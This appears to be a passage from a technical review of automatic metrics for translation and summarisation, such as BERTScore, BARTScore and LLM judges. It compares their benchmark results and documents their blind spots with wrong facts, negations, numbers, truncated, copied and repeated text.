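The order changed in 2025, when simple reference-based metrics did better than most trained ones, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). BERTScore had the third-highest segment-level accuracy, 0.553, behind chrF and YiSi-1, which also matches contextual embeddings and uses idf weights. COMET-22 had 0.539. GPT-4.1, which graded the translations without references, had only 0.489 at the segment level but the best system-level result, 0.849.

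The organisers changed the test by choosing difficult source texts, using longer passages, and covering 16 language pairs instead of three, including translation into Bhojpuri and Maasai. The averages in the table use the 14 pairs with references. To check whether the new system-level measure was responsible for BERTScore's result, the organisers switched back to plain pairwise accuracy, but the result changed only from 0.770 to 0.772.

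COMET-22's problem arose partly because some developers tune their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, which makes those metrics less useful for judging the results. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BERTScore's fell from 0.770 to 0.764. This removed BERTScore's system-level lead, but the organisers did not repeat the check for single translations.

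Trained metrics may also have done worse because many of the language pairs were new. Lavie and colleagues note that these metrics perform less well on unfamiliar kinds of text and tend to give low scores to translations into languages with little training data. A zero-shot metric doesn't depend on earlier ratings, though its underlying model still has to cover the language. The organisers call the overall result surprising and say it needs further analysis.

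The 2025 result did not hold in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a technical report on translation models, reproduces part of the official 2026 ranking, which covers eight priority language pairs. In the part it reproduces, BERTScore was again behind COMET-22, and also behind chrF and spBLEU. A judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830 without seeing a reference.

In 2026, BERTScore was weak mainly at grading single translations. Its system-level result was 0.858, not very far behind Gemini's 0.924. At the segment level, where the new measure correlates differences in score between translations, BERTScore had 0.496 and Gemini 0.736. BERTScore is therefore a closer substitute for Gemini when a developer wants to know which of two systems is better on average than when they want to find the bad translations in a batch.

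### Not every judge is better

When a language model acts as a judge, its size matters a great deal. In the 2025 ranking, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.466 and Mistral 7B 0.401, compared with BERTScore's 0.662. In the 2026 ranking, a judge based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 0.697, only 0.020 more than BERTScore. Someone who replaces BERTScore with a small local judge to save money could get worse grades.

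Thompson and Post found with PRISM in 2020 that likelihood works much better for rating translations when the language model has a reference. The result of one 2025 entry, UvA-MT, fits this finding. UvA-MT rated each translation by the average likelihood that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gave its tokens. Like BARTScore's faithfulness version, it used no references or human ratings. It scored 0.465, below every baseline in the 2025 table except the dummy that uses only the source.

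### How large does a difference have to be?

The difference between two systems' metric scores can be statistically significant even when people would not notice a difference between the systems. For each metric, Lavie and colleagues estimated two thresholds from all the language pairs with references. The first is the score gap at which the metric difference has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The second is the score gap at which human raters have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between the same two systems.

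| Metric | Metric's difference is significant | Human difference is significant |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| BERTScore (without rescaling) | 0.0029 | 0.014 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |

For BERTScore, the second threshold is nearly five times the first. A gap of 0.005 would usually pass a significance test on the BERTScores, but it would be weak evidence that people prefer one system. These thresholds are for F1 with the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, so they may not apply to other versions of BERTScore. Lavie and colleagues also warn against using them instead of significance tests or human evaluation.

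### Open answers in Greek examinations

Open exam questions are a harder test for BERTScore, because an answer can resemble the official solution and still be wrong. *Pass or Fail?* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) tested four language models on questions from Greek admission exams for selective schools and for universities. It graded the open answers with BERTScore and with a judge, Gemma 3 27B, which compared each answer with the official solution and gave it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The table shows the averages as percentages.

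| Model | BERTScore, school exams | Judge, school exams | BERTScore, university exams | Judge, university exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.11 | 45.48 | 65.68 | 30.81 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.31 | 69.93 | 64.77 | 59.33 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.36 | 83.46 | 66.88 | 74.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.29 | 84.21 | 63.86 | 75.49 |

On the school exams, BERTScore and the judge ranked the four models in the same order. On the university exams, BERTScore ranked the judge's best model last and the judge's worst model, Llama, second. BERTScore also made the models look almost equal. Its scores on the university exams spanned 3 points, compared with 45 for the judge.

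Llama's two scores on the university exams, 65.68% from BERTScore and 30.81% from the judge, measure different things. The judge's figure is a share of the available marks, while BERTScore's is an average similarity between tokens, which can be high even for unrelated texts. Kyriazi and colleagues conclude from the difference that BERTScore overrates Llama, but the order of the models and the size of the gaps between them are better evidence.

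The study has no human grades for these answers, so it has no direct evidence that the judge was right. But the multiple-choice and true/false questions in each set of exams, which a program could mark by checking for the correct option, give the judge some indirect support. Llama got the fewest of these right in both sets. On the university exams it got 49%, while Qwen, which BERTScore ranked below Llama, got 66%.

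A wrong answer to one of the mathematics questions got a high BERTScore. Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 sweets between them. Orpheus gives Hypatia some of his, which doubles her number and leaves him with three more than she has. The task is to find how many each had at first, and the correct answer is 21 for Orpheus and 6 for Hypatia. Llama's answer was 15 and 12, the numbers after the gift. It scored 0.71, probably in part because the official solution also mentions 15 and 12 in an intermediate step, so the wrong numbers had exact matches.

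The judge scored the answer 0, but its explanation was wrong. 15 and 12 add up to 27 and differ by three, yet the explanation listed them as meeting none of the problem's conditions. A human examiner might have given partial credit for finding the later numbers.

In other cases the judge was too lenient. When a question on Ancient Greek asked which word a pronoun referred to, Gemma-4-26B named the wrong one. The judge noted the error but still gave 0.25 because the answer showed some understanding of the passage. Kyriazi and colleagues call the leniency slight and suggest stricter instructions or a different judge. Such leniency raises the marks of weak answers, but it is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap between two models.

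### Cost and repeatability

BERTScore's main advantages over a good LLM judge are that it needs little computation and gives the same result every time. It can score thousands of sentences in under a minute on a consumer graphics card. TransRubric, the judge the Tencent Hunyuan Team used in *Hy-MT3*, averages the grades of two large models, one of which has 397 billion parameters. Each model reads the source and the translation and lists the errors before giving a score. That much computation is reasonable for a final evaluation, but it can be too much for a developer who wants to score thousands of texts after every small change.

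A judge can also give the same text a different grade on each run. The Tencent Hunyuan Team had TransRubric grade 651 translations between Chinese and English ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of 3.31 points on average. When ten professional annotators graded the same translations once each, the average standard deviation was 15.57 points.

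This comparison favors the judge, because it sets repeated runs of the same two models against ten different people. A fairer test would compare the judge's runs with one person grading the same texts several times, or ten people with ten different judges. A judge's scores can also be consistent but wrong. In a test of which of two translations was better, TransRubric agreed with the experts' final scores on 59.9% of pairs. The ten annotators averaged 54.7%, although three of them did better than TransRubric.

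Run-to-run variation matters more for decisions about single texts, such as whether to send a translation to a human editor, than for comparisons of whole systems. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,000 translations reduces a standard deviation of 3.31 points to 3.31/√1,000, or about 0.1 points. BERTScore gives the same score for the same texts, model and settings, apart from tiny rounding differences, so anyone with the files can check a published result.

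### The need for a reference

BERTScore and MoverScore were designed to compare a candidate with a reference, and collecting references can cost more than running a language-model judge. WMT's 2025 competition had no references for English–Italian or English–Maasai, so BERTScore is missing from those results. The language-model judges GPT-4.1 and GEMBA-v2 scored 0.611 and 0.638 on the two pairs. BARTScore can work from the source alone, but UvA-MT, which takes a similar approach, scored only 0.485 on the same data.

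Even when a reference exists, it may be poor. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs in which human raters placed the reference clearly above every system with pairs in which it ranked much lower. BERTScore's average system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.148 lower for the pairs with weak references, while that of COMET-22, which also uses the source, was only 0.043 lower. Several metrics that used no reference did better on the pairs with weak references, by up to 0.201, so the two groups probably differ in other ways too. But the metrics that rely most on the reference had the largest drops.

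As translation systems improve, more of their output may be better than the reference. BERTScore can't score such output above the reference, because a copy of the reference gets the highest possible score and a better translation loses points wherever its wording differs. *REBEAL* (2026) compares human references with the systems in earlier WMT competitions. In 2022 and 2023, the reference came first for five of six language pairs. In 2024, the four references ranked 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th.

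The 2024 ranks probably make the references look worse than they were. Freitag and colleagues explain that for English–German and English–Spanish, the raters judged translations of speech against an automatic transcript that contained errors. The human translators had worked from a correct version, so raters could mark a correct translation as wrong. This affected the references that ranked 6th, 8th and 9th. The 6th-ranked German reference came second for literary texts and third for social media posts, neither of which involved a transcript. The Japanese–Chinese raters used a corrected transcript, and the reference for that pair came second overall.

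## Do the metrics notice wrong facts, numbers and negations?

BERTScore and MoverScore often give high scores to text that keeps the reference's wording but changes a fact. BARTScore can be much better at catching these errors in news summaries when it uses the source article, but most of this advantage disappears when summaries rephrase the article freely. Models trained to judge whether one text implies another are generally better at finding such errors.

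Zhang and colleagues reported the problem in the paper that introduced BERTScore. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations by human rating, by BERTScore and by BLEU, with rank 1 for the translation closest to its reference. The table shows four cases in which the BERTScore and human ranks differed widely.

| Reference | Candidate | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
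| … knowledge of the German language | … knowledge of English | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| On Monday night Hungary closed its … border | Hungary had in the night of Tuesday closed its … border | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| His car was still running in the driveway | His car was still in the driveway | 299 | 49 | 71 |
| One was a man of about 5ft 11in tall | One of the men was about 1,80 metres in size | 124 | 551 | 528 |

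People ranked the translation with the wrong language third from last, while BERTScore ranked it in the top quarter. BERTScore ranked the translation with the man's height lower than people did, although the height is correct in both versions. BLEU made similar mistakes and ranked the "Tuesday" translation even higher than BERTScore did. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples because the rankings disagreed, so the examples show the kinds of error that BERTScore misses but not how often it misses them.

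### Why a wrong word can match so well

BERTScore compares words by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is high when two words are used in similar ways. This lets it match synonyms such as "foreign" and "imported", but it also closely matches many words that exclude each other, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", because most sentences that contain one could contain the other.

Averaging then hides much of the remaining difference. Suppose a reference has ten tokens, and a candidate copies nine of them but replaces the last with a wrong one whose similarity to the original is 0.8. The candidate's average is (9 + 0.8)/10 = 0.98. A correct paraphrase that keeps six tokens and replaces four with synonyms, each with a similarity of 0.9, averages 0.96. The false sentence scores higher even though its wrong word is a worse match than any of the synonyms.

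Idf weights can help if the wrong word is rare. If that word has six times the weight of every other token, the false sentence's average falls to (9 + 6 × 0.8)/15 = 0.92. But if the wrong word is common and has a tenth of the weight of every other token, the average rises to 0.998. Idf weighting is therefore more likely to help with a wrong name than with a wrong "not".

BERTScore fails on the height example for a different reason. It doesn't convert feet to metres, so it can only compare the vectors of "5", "ft" and "11" with those of "1", "80" and "metres".

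### Can BERTScore tell a correct translation from a wrong one?

Hanna and Bojar used sentences with two correct translations and at least one wrong one. They took one correct translation as the reference and checked whether BERTScore scored the other higher than the wrong ones. Each German sentence in their first dataset, TQ-AutoTest, contains a particular difficulty, such as an ambiguous word or a reflexive verb.

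BERTScore passed 75.5% of these tests. BLEU passed 36.2%, which is no better than chance. Random scores would pass about 38% of the tests, because in 71% of them the correct translation had to beat two wrong ones.

BERTScore's accuracy was 100% for ambiguous words and 85.7% for names and terminology, where a mistake usually produces an obviously different word. It was only 42.9% for function words and 40.0% for punctuation. In one example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", the correct alternative is "You're crazy, right?", and the wrong translations are "You're crazy, or?" and "You're crazy, are not you?". Some categories are very small, however. Three correct answers out of seven would give 42.9%, and two out of five would give 40.0%.

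The second dataset, PE2rr, has machine translations with their errors marked. Each comes with two correct translations, one made by correcting the machine's output and the other made independently from the German. Hanna and Bojar ran the test twice, using each correct translation in turn as the reference. For sentences with each type of error, the table shows how often BERTScore gave a higher score to the other correct translation than to the uncorrected output.

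| Error in the machine's output | Reference: independent translation | Reference: corrected output |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated word | 100.0% | 72.7% |
| Wrong inflection | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Wrong word order | 97.0% | 44.4% |

With the independent translation as reference, BERTScore nearly always scored a corrected version of the machine's output above the output itself, though the two differed in little except the errors. When the corrected version was the reference, the comparison was between a faulty near-copy of it and a correct sentence in different words. BERTScore then ranked the correct sentence higher no more often than chance for every error type except untranslated words.

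This suggests that BERTScore detects most of these errors but often penalises them less than a harmless change of wording. BLEU has the same problem more severely, with accuracies below 50% in the first test and below 13% in the second. Many sentences contained several errors, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of each type. BERTScore's accuracy in the harder test rose with the number of errors in the sentence.

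BERTScore did better on the third dataset, which consists of essays by non-native speakers of English, with several people's corrections of each sentence. Hanna and Bojar used one person's corrected sentence as the reference. They applied another person's corrections to the original, either completely or with one to five errors left in. The fully corrected version had a higher average BERTScore every time, by between 0.009 and 0.019. BLEU did not consistently score it higher.

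Hanna and Bojar also conclude that BERTScore ranks sentences by how many errors they contain, because the average score fell from 0.841 with one error to 0.812 with five. But the five-error average covers only sentences that had at least five errors to begin with. The average for fully corrected versions of the same groups of sentences fell by the same amount, from 0.850 to 0.821, so the decline may come from the sentences being harder rather than from the extra errors.

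### Negations and dropped words

Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, tested negation on 2,000 texts from CNN/Daily Mail. A program inserted negations, for example changing "he's a very complete player" to "he's not a very complete player", and each metric compared the result with the original. BERTScore (with or without idf weights), MoverScore and BLEU all averaged between 0.81 and 0.86, where an exact copy would get about 1.

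Correct rewordings can score lower than that. In Hanna and Bojar's tests, pairs of correct translations averaged a BERTScore of 0.815 in TQ-AutoTest and 0.587 in PE2rr. Both studies rescaled their scores but used different models, so the comparison is rough.

Koch and colleagues point out that they had no human ratings of the negated texts, so it isn't clear how far the scores should have fallen. Their negation tool was experimental and may have negated only part of a long sentence. In the example above, it didn't negate the claims that the player is quick and in great form.

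Moving a negation doesn't always reverse the meaning, either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the reference says that most Republicans "don't see Trump's temperament as a problem", and the candidate says that they "see Trump's temperament is not a problem". BERTScore ranked the candidate 34th and people ranked it 290th, but the candidate's fault is its grammar, since it means almost the same as the reference.

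BERTScore and MoverScore responded much more clearly to dropped words, falling steadily to near zero as Koch and colleagues deleted more words at random. When they deleted only words such as "the" and "a", BERTScore fell less than BLEU, which is reasonable for a metric of meaning. But BERTScore also stayed above BLEU when the missing words were nouns, verbs or adjectives. Losing a single important word can still lower the score very little, as with the car that was no longer "running".

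In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) show how much this can matter for whole passages. They asked seven language models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Depending on the version of the task, the models received the abstracts of the original studies, received abstracts whose factual claims had been reversed, or had to rely on their own knowledge. A panel of three language-model judges compared each conclusion with the published one and graded it from 0 to 5. The table shows averages over the seven models.

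| Evidence given to the models | Judges' grade | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 0.839 |
| True abstracts | 2.73 | 0.841 |
| Reversed abstracts | 1.05 | 0.843 |

When the evidence was false, the judges' grades fell by more than half, but BERTScore rose slightly, falling for only one of the seven models. A conclusion that a drug raises mortality uses nearly the same words as one that it lowers mortality, so BERTScore has little basis for distinguishing them.

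Ha and colleagues also compared the judges' grades with those of people who had medical or biological training, and found a Pearson's r between 0.65 and 0.81. This check only used conclusions written from true abstracts or without an abstract, so it doesn't directly confirm the low grades for the reversed evidence. Still, those grades fell so far that it's hard to believe BERTScore was right.

### Numbers in financial text

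In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed only the numbers in sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. In one example, revenue increases by 3.56%, 4% or 40% in three versions of the same sentence. BERTScore gives the 4% and 40% versions a higher similarity (0.9764) than the 3.56% and 4% versions (0.9639).

The tokenizer is probably part of the reason. It splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", while "4" and "40" are single tokens. The sentences with 4% and 40% therefore line up token by token, but "56" has no obvious counterpart in the sentence with 4%. Huang and colleagues also suggest that "4" matches "40" because they share a digit. But the model treats them as separate vocabulary entries, so a more likely explanation is that both often appear before a percent sign.

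However, BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to the size of a number. In their main test, Huang and colleagues created up to nine variants of a sentence and checked whether the variant with the closest number scored higher than the one with the most distant. By chance, this would happen in 50% of cases. With the standard BERT model, it happened in 92% of cases for random changes and 83% for changes that followed a rule, such as adding a decimal or multiplying by ten.

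Ordering all the variants was harder. Kendall's τ was 0.54 for random changes and 0.34 for rule-based ones, so about 77% and 67% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. FinBERT, a version of BERT further trained on financial documents, did almost equally well on every test, so the extra training did not solve the problem.

The weakest results came from comparing changes in different sentences. BERTScore should rate the pair whose numbers are closer together as more similar, but it did so in only 67% of cases for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones. Huang and colleagues call the 48% result effectively random.

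Part of this failure may come from defining closeness as the absolute difference between the numbers. By this measure, going from 500 to 550 is a bigger change than going from 2 to 20, though most readers of a financial report would probably disagree. The definition also gives "15%" and "15M" the same value, 15. If it ignores units throughout, replacing "110 million" with "0.11 billion" would count as a large change even though the amount is the same. The comparisons within a single sentence are better evidence, and they show that the metric is somewhat sensitive to numbers but not reliable enough to check a financial report.

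### When the topic matches but the meaning doesn't

Averaging over a long text can't explain mistakes on phrases of a few words. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found many such mistakes when they asked AI systems to name early research directions that later became important. Both the predictions and the reference answers are short machine learning phrases.

For the reference "long-context understanding in large language models", BERTScore gave the correct match, "long-context dependence and context window limitations", 90.1 out of 100, but gave "interpretability and mechanistic understanding deficits" 91.2. For "retrieval-augmented language models", it scored "program-aided and code-interpreted reasoning" (89.8) above "retrieval-augmented generation" (89.6).

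Zhou and colleagues explain that phrases from the same field share many similar words, such as "learning", "model" and "training", so the word that identifies the topic has too little influence on the score. They did not rescale the scores, but doing so would not help because it preserves the order of the matches.

These are selected examples from a single topic, but the overall scores discriminate just as poorly. BERTScores for individual phrases ranged only from 86.1 to 87.8 across seven systems. A language-model judge, which accepted a match only if both phrases named the same research topic, gave the systems F1 scores between 3.0% and 7.1%. Human annotators using the same criterion gave scores between 5.0% and 9.0%. Someone who saw only the BERTScores could conclude that all seven systems did well.

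### Does likelihood do better?

Likelihood can penalise a wrong word much more heavily than cosine similarity does. If BART gives the wrong city a probability of 0.0001 and would have given the right one 0.5, the log-probability falls by ln(5,000), or about 8.5, while the cosine might fall only from 1 to 0.8. But BARTScore also averages over tokens, which dilutes the penalty for one wrong word, and that penalty is large only if BART gives the wrong word a low probability.

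Yuan and colleagues tested this on three sets of summaries. Rank19 pairs each of 373 source sentences with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and a metric has to score the correct one higher. The two QAGS datasets contain 235 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles and 239 summaries from XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. For both QAGS datasets, people had judged whether each summary sentence was factually correct. QAGS is also the name of a metric that uses questions to check summaries.

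| Metric | Rank19 (accuracy) | QAGS-CNN (Pearson) | QAGS-XSUM (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.630 | 0.459 | 0.097 |
| BARTScore, plain | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.009 |
| MoverScore | 0.713 | 0.414 | 0.054 |
| BERTScore | 0.713 | 0.576 | 0.024 |
| QAGS | 0.721 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 0.780 | 0.479 | 0.025 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on news summaries | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.184 |
| Human baseline | 0.839 | – | – |

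On Rank19, the fine-tuned BARTScore got about 312 of the 373 pairs right, one fewer than the human baseline. Plain BARTScore got about 255, while BERTScore and MoverScore each got 266, so scoring by likelihood was not enough by itself to beat the matching metrics on this test. Plain BARTScore did beat both on QAGS-CNN.

On QAGS-XSUM, even the fine-tuned version had a correlation of 0.184. With 239 summaries, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.06 to 0.30. The correlation is probably real, but it is too weak to be useful for checking individual summaries.

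The paper doesn't explain the drop, but the cause may be how the summaries are worded, since every metric did much worse on XSUM, even ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs. Summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles often copy whole phrases, so a departure from the article's wording may be a sign of an error. XSUM summaries usually rephrase the article, so a correct summary can depart from its wording as much as a false one. This would make both likelihood metrics and matching metrics less accurate.

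BARTScore may also have had a separate problem on XSUM, because the summaries came from another BART model fine-tuned on that dataset. If an article gives only a politician's surname, that model might add the first name of a better-known politician with the same surname. A second BART model could easily assign the same mistake a high probability. Fine-tuning on CNN/Daily Mail may also have led the scoring model to give higher probability to summaries that stay close to the article. Testing the same BARTScore on XSUM summaries from an unrelated model would help separate these explanations.

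### Checking whether one text implies another

A more direct approach is natural language inference (NLI), the task behind the MNLI dataset used in MoverScore. An NLI model can check a summary by estimating the probability that the article implies it. Because the model makes one prediction about the article and summary together, a single "not" can change the result however many other words match.

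*TRUE* (2022), a benchmark of factual consistency, combines datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. It measures how often a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one (ROC AUC). Guessing would give 50%. Two NLI methods averaged 81.5% and 81.4%, and a method that generates and answers questions averaged 80.7%. BARTScore came next with 72.2%. Averaging the scores of the top three methods improved on the best single result by 4.5 points, which suggests that they miss different errors.

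*Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) points out that a metric with a high AUC can still fail to flag errors in practice. Suppose that in one dataset every consistent text has a BARTScore of −1.0 and every inconsistent one has −1.5, while in another dataset the scores are −2.0 and −2.5. The AUC is 100% in both, but a cut-off of −1.75 would accept everything in the first dataset and reject everything in the second, so its accuracy would be 50% if half the texts in each were consistent. Users therefore need to check the cut-off on their own kind of text. Those who use BERTScore to flag errors should choose precision, as *TRUE* recommends, because F1 and recall also penalise a summary for what it leaves out.

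*MENLI* (2022) applies NLI to translations as well as summaries. On its adversarial tests, BERTScore and MoverScore performed at or below chance. For translation, the NLI metrics beat the best standard metric not trained on human ratings by roughly 30% to 50%. Combining NLI with existing metrics improved agreement with human ratings by 5% to 30% and robustness by 15% to 30%. Combining them makes sense because an NLI model may score a clumsy sentence highly if its meaning is correct.

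When BERTScore runs on an NLI model, it uses the model's token vectors but not its prediction about whether the texts contradict each other. Koch and colleagues ran BERTScore with a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI in their negation test, and the negated texts still averaged above 0.8. NUBIA, a trained metric that includes an NLI model, gave negated texts the lowest average in the study, 0.65, although it scored only 50 texts.

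NLI models also make mistakes. *TRUE* does not count a chatbot's opinions as factual claims, but an NLI model may mark "I love that film" as unsupported because no source text implies it. Huang and colleagues propose comparing numerical values explicitly, alongside the embeddings. A program could convert "5ft 11in" and "1,80 metres" to the same unit before comparing them, which would prevent the mistake in Zhang and colleagues' example.

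Language-model judges are another option, and their scores responded strongly to the false evidence in *MedMeta*. But *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that no single factuality metric is robust, general and efficient all at once, especially when the errors are subtle. It proposes testing metrics on texts with increasingly serious errors, because a metric can detect errors and still score a wrong date lower than a wrong diagnosis.

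## Do they notice text that is cut, copied, repeated or reordered?

BERTScore and BARTScore can both score a summary higher after its ending is removed, and BARTScore can score a text higher for repeating itself. Which kinds of damage they fail to detect depends largely on whether the score measures precision, recall or a mixture of the two.

Most of the evidence comes from stress tests by Tianxing He and colleagues in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They took two human-written texts for the same source and used one as the candidate and the other as the reference. They scored the candidate, damaged it, and scored it again with the source and reference unchanged. A metric failed if the damaged candidates did not score lower on average than the originals.

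Most kinds of damage came in several levels, and the score had to fall at every step. The level is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the damaged text from the original, divided by the original's length. Cutting 20 tokens from a 100-token text, for example, gives a level of 0.2.

For summarization, He and colleagues used 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The dataset's own summary of each article, usually three sentences long, was the candidate, and ten other human-written summaries were the references. For translation, they used 1,000 German-to-English pairs from WMT 2021, most of them single sentences, and 100 Chinese-to-English passages from TED talks that averaged seven sentences.

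The metrics passed most of the tests. For four of the tests, the table shows which variants the paper lists as failing. The researchers tried two versions of BARTScore, one fine-tuned on news summaries and the other on both news summaries and paraphrases, both without prompts. A variant may be listed as failing because only one version failed or because it failed on only one dataset.

| Variant | End cut off | Source copied | Phrase repeated | Sentences switched |
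|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | fails | – | – | – |
| BERTScore recall | – | fails | – | – |
| BERTScore F1 | fails | – | – | – |
| BARTScore precision | fails | – | fails | – |
| BARTScore recall | – | fails | fails | fails |
| BARTScore F score | fails | fails | fails | – |
| BARTScore faithfulness | fails | fails | fails | – |
| MoverScore | – | – | – | – |

### Cutting off the end

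When He and colleagues removed more and more tokens from the end of the summaries, BERTScore's recall fell, but its precision rose enough that F1 did not fall. They suspect that different summaries of an article agree more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end would remove the candidate's worst-matching tokens.

An example with invented similarities shows how this can happen. The candidate and the reference have 20 tokens each. In the summary pair, tokens in the first half match at 0.9 and tokens in the second half at 0.6. In the translation pair, all tokens match at 0.95. After the cut, tokens in the second half of the reference can only match the remaining candidate tokens at 0.5.

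| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, complete | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Summary, second half cut | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Translation, complete | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Translation, second half cut | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The second pair of rows fits the results on the WMT data, where every metric passed this test. He and colleagues explain that the two human translations of a WMT sentence mostly differ by only a few tokens, so a cut removes good matches and the loss is easy to detect. However, some metrics failed the same test on the longer TED passages, so metrics can miss cuts in translations too.

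BARTScore's precision and faithfulness versions fail for a similar reason. BART predicts text from left to right, so cutting the end leaves the probabilities of the earlier tokens unchanged. If the first half of a summary averages −1 per token and the second half −2, removing the second half raises the score from −1.5 to about −1. The end-of-text marker may lower the score, but it is only one token. The recall version passes because BART must predict the whole reference from a summary that lacks part of its content.

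Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) give figures for a longer document in *Sci2Pol*. They had a language model write a policy brief, a short article that explains a scientific paper to policymakers, and compared it with the brief written by the scientific paper's own authors. They then deleted sections of the model's brief one at a time, starting with the policy implications.

| Part of the brief that remains | Precision | Recall | F1 |
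|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Three quarters | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Half | 0.883 | 0.855 | 0.869 |
| One quarter | 0.883 | 0.817 | 0.849 |
| Only the title | 0.874 | 0.784 | 0.826 |

BERTScore's F1 was highest when half the brief was missing. Wu and colleagues conclude that BERTScore stays high even when key sections are missing, and they use a language-model judge for this task instead. The result comes from a single brief, but precision rose as it did with the news summaries.

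The fall at the bottom of the table looks small partly because of the scale. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83, which is about right for BERTScore's default English model, would turn the F1 scores for the full brief, the half brief and the title into about 0.20, 0.23 and −0.02. The title alone would then score no better than an unrelated sentence. So BERTScore did respond when nearly all the text was cut, and its clearest failure was on the first two deletions.

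Recall did not help much there either. It rose slightly after the first deletion, even though the reference tokens had fewer possible matches. That could not happen if every remaining token kept the same vector, so presumably the vectors changed slightly when the surrounding text did. BERTScore also ignores everything after the first 510 tokens, so it cannot detect a cut made beyond that point in a long document.

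### Copying the source

A summarisation system could return the whole article instead of summarising it. The table shows what happened to the scores when He and colleagues replaced each summary with its source article. The BARTScore figures are for the version fine-tuned on news summaries, and the BERTScores appear to be rescaled.

| Variant | Human summary | Copied article |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
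| BERTScore recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| BARTScore precision | −2.718 | −3.022 |
| BARTScore recall | −3.249 | −2.834 |
| BARTScore F score | −2.984 | −2.928 |
| BARTScore faithfulness | −1.376 | −0.368 |

Recall rises for the copied article because an article contains most of what any summary of it mentions. BERTScore's F1 still scores the copied article lower than the human summary, since precision falls much further than recall rises. BARTScore's F score is higher for the copied article. The margin is small for this version but larger for the version also trained on paraphrases, which scores the copied article −3.583 and the human summary −3.887.

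The faithfulness version of BARTScore has the largest failure. Its scores correspond to a typical token probability of about 25% for the human summary and 69% for the copied article, because BART can easily predict an article when the same article is its input. The higher score is acceptable as a measure of factuality, since a complete copy adds no false statements, and is wrong only if someone reads it as a measure of summary quality.

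He and colleagues blame averaging over tokens, which hides the length of the copied text. When they used the total log-likelihood instead, the human summary correctly scored higher (−82.95) than the copy (−166.25). But they advise against this as a general solution because it favours very short summaries. They suggest simpler checks, such as rejecting outputs that closely match the source or are much longer than a summary should be.

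### Repeating a phrase

In the repetition test, He et al. added 10, 20 or 30 more copies of each candidate's last four words to its end. One damaged text from their Wikipedia data ends "dissensions that occur. dissensions that occur. dissensions that occur." The table gives BARTScore's average scores.

| Text and version of BARTScore | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
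| Summaries, news, precision | −2.718 | −2.122 | −1.675 | −1.451 |
| Summaries, news, recall | −3.249 | −3.246 | −3.251 | −3.252 |
| Summaries, news, F score | −2.984 | −2.684 | −2.463 | −2.351 |
| Summaries, news, faithfulness | −1.376 | −1.486 | −1.224 | −1.091 |
| Summaries, paraphrases, recall | −3.751 | −3.710 | −3.693 | −3.685 |
| Translations, news, F score | −2.168 | −1.889 | −1.721 | −1.652 |
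| Translations, paraphrases, F score | −1.868 | −1.956 | −1.864 | −1.839 |

When a phrase is repeated several times, a language model assigns it a higher probability of appearing again. He and colleagues plotted the probability that GPT-2, an older text generator, gave each token as "hard to miss." was repeated, and it rose with every copy. The repeated tokens then raise the average, as other predictable filler does.

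The first few copies can still lower the score, because BART gives the phrase a low probability of recurring. This is probably why the faithfulness score is lower than the original text's after ten copies and exceeds it only after twenty. The precision score is already much higher after ten copies.

The paper lists every BARTScore variant as failing, but recall fails much less severely. The repeated text appears only in the input, and the reference that BART has to predict stays the same. The news version's recall changed by no more than 0.003 in either direction, so it did not penalize the repetition but did not reward it either.

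BERTScore is not listed as failing, but its formula does little to penalize repetition. Greedy matching lets every repeated word match the same word in the reference. If identical words always had identical vectors, the candidate "man walks two dogs two dogs two dogs" would have a precision and recall of 1 against the reference "man walks two dogs". The score can drop only because repetition changes the words' contextual vectors.

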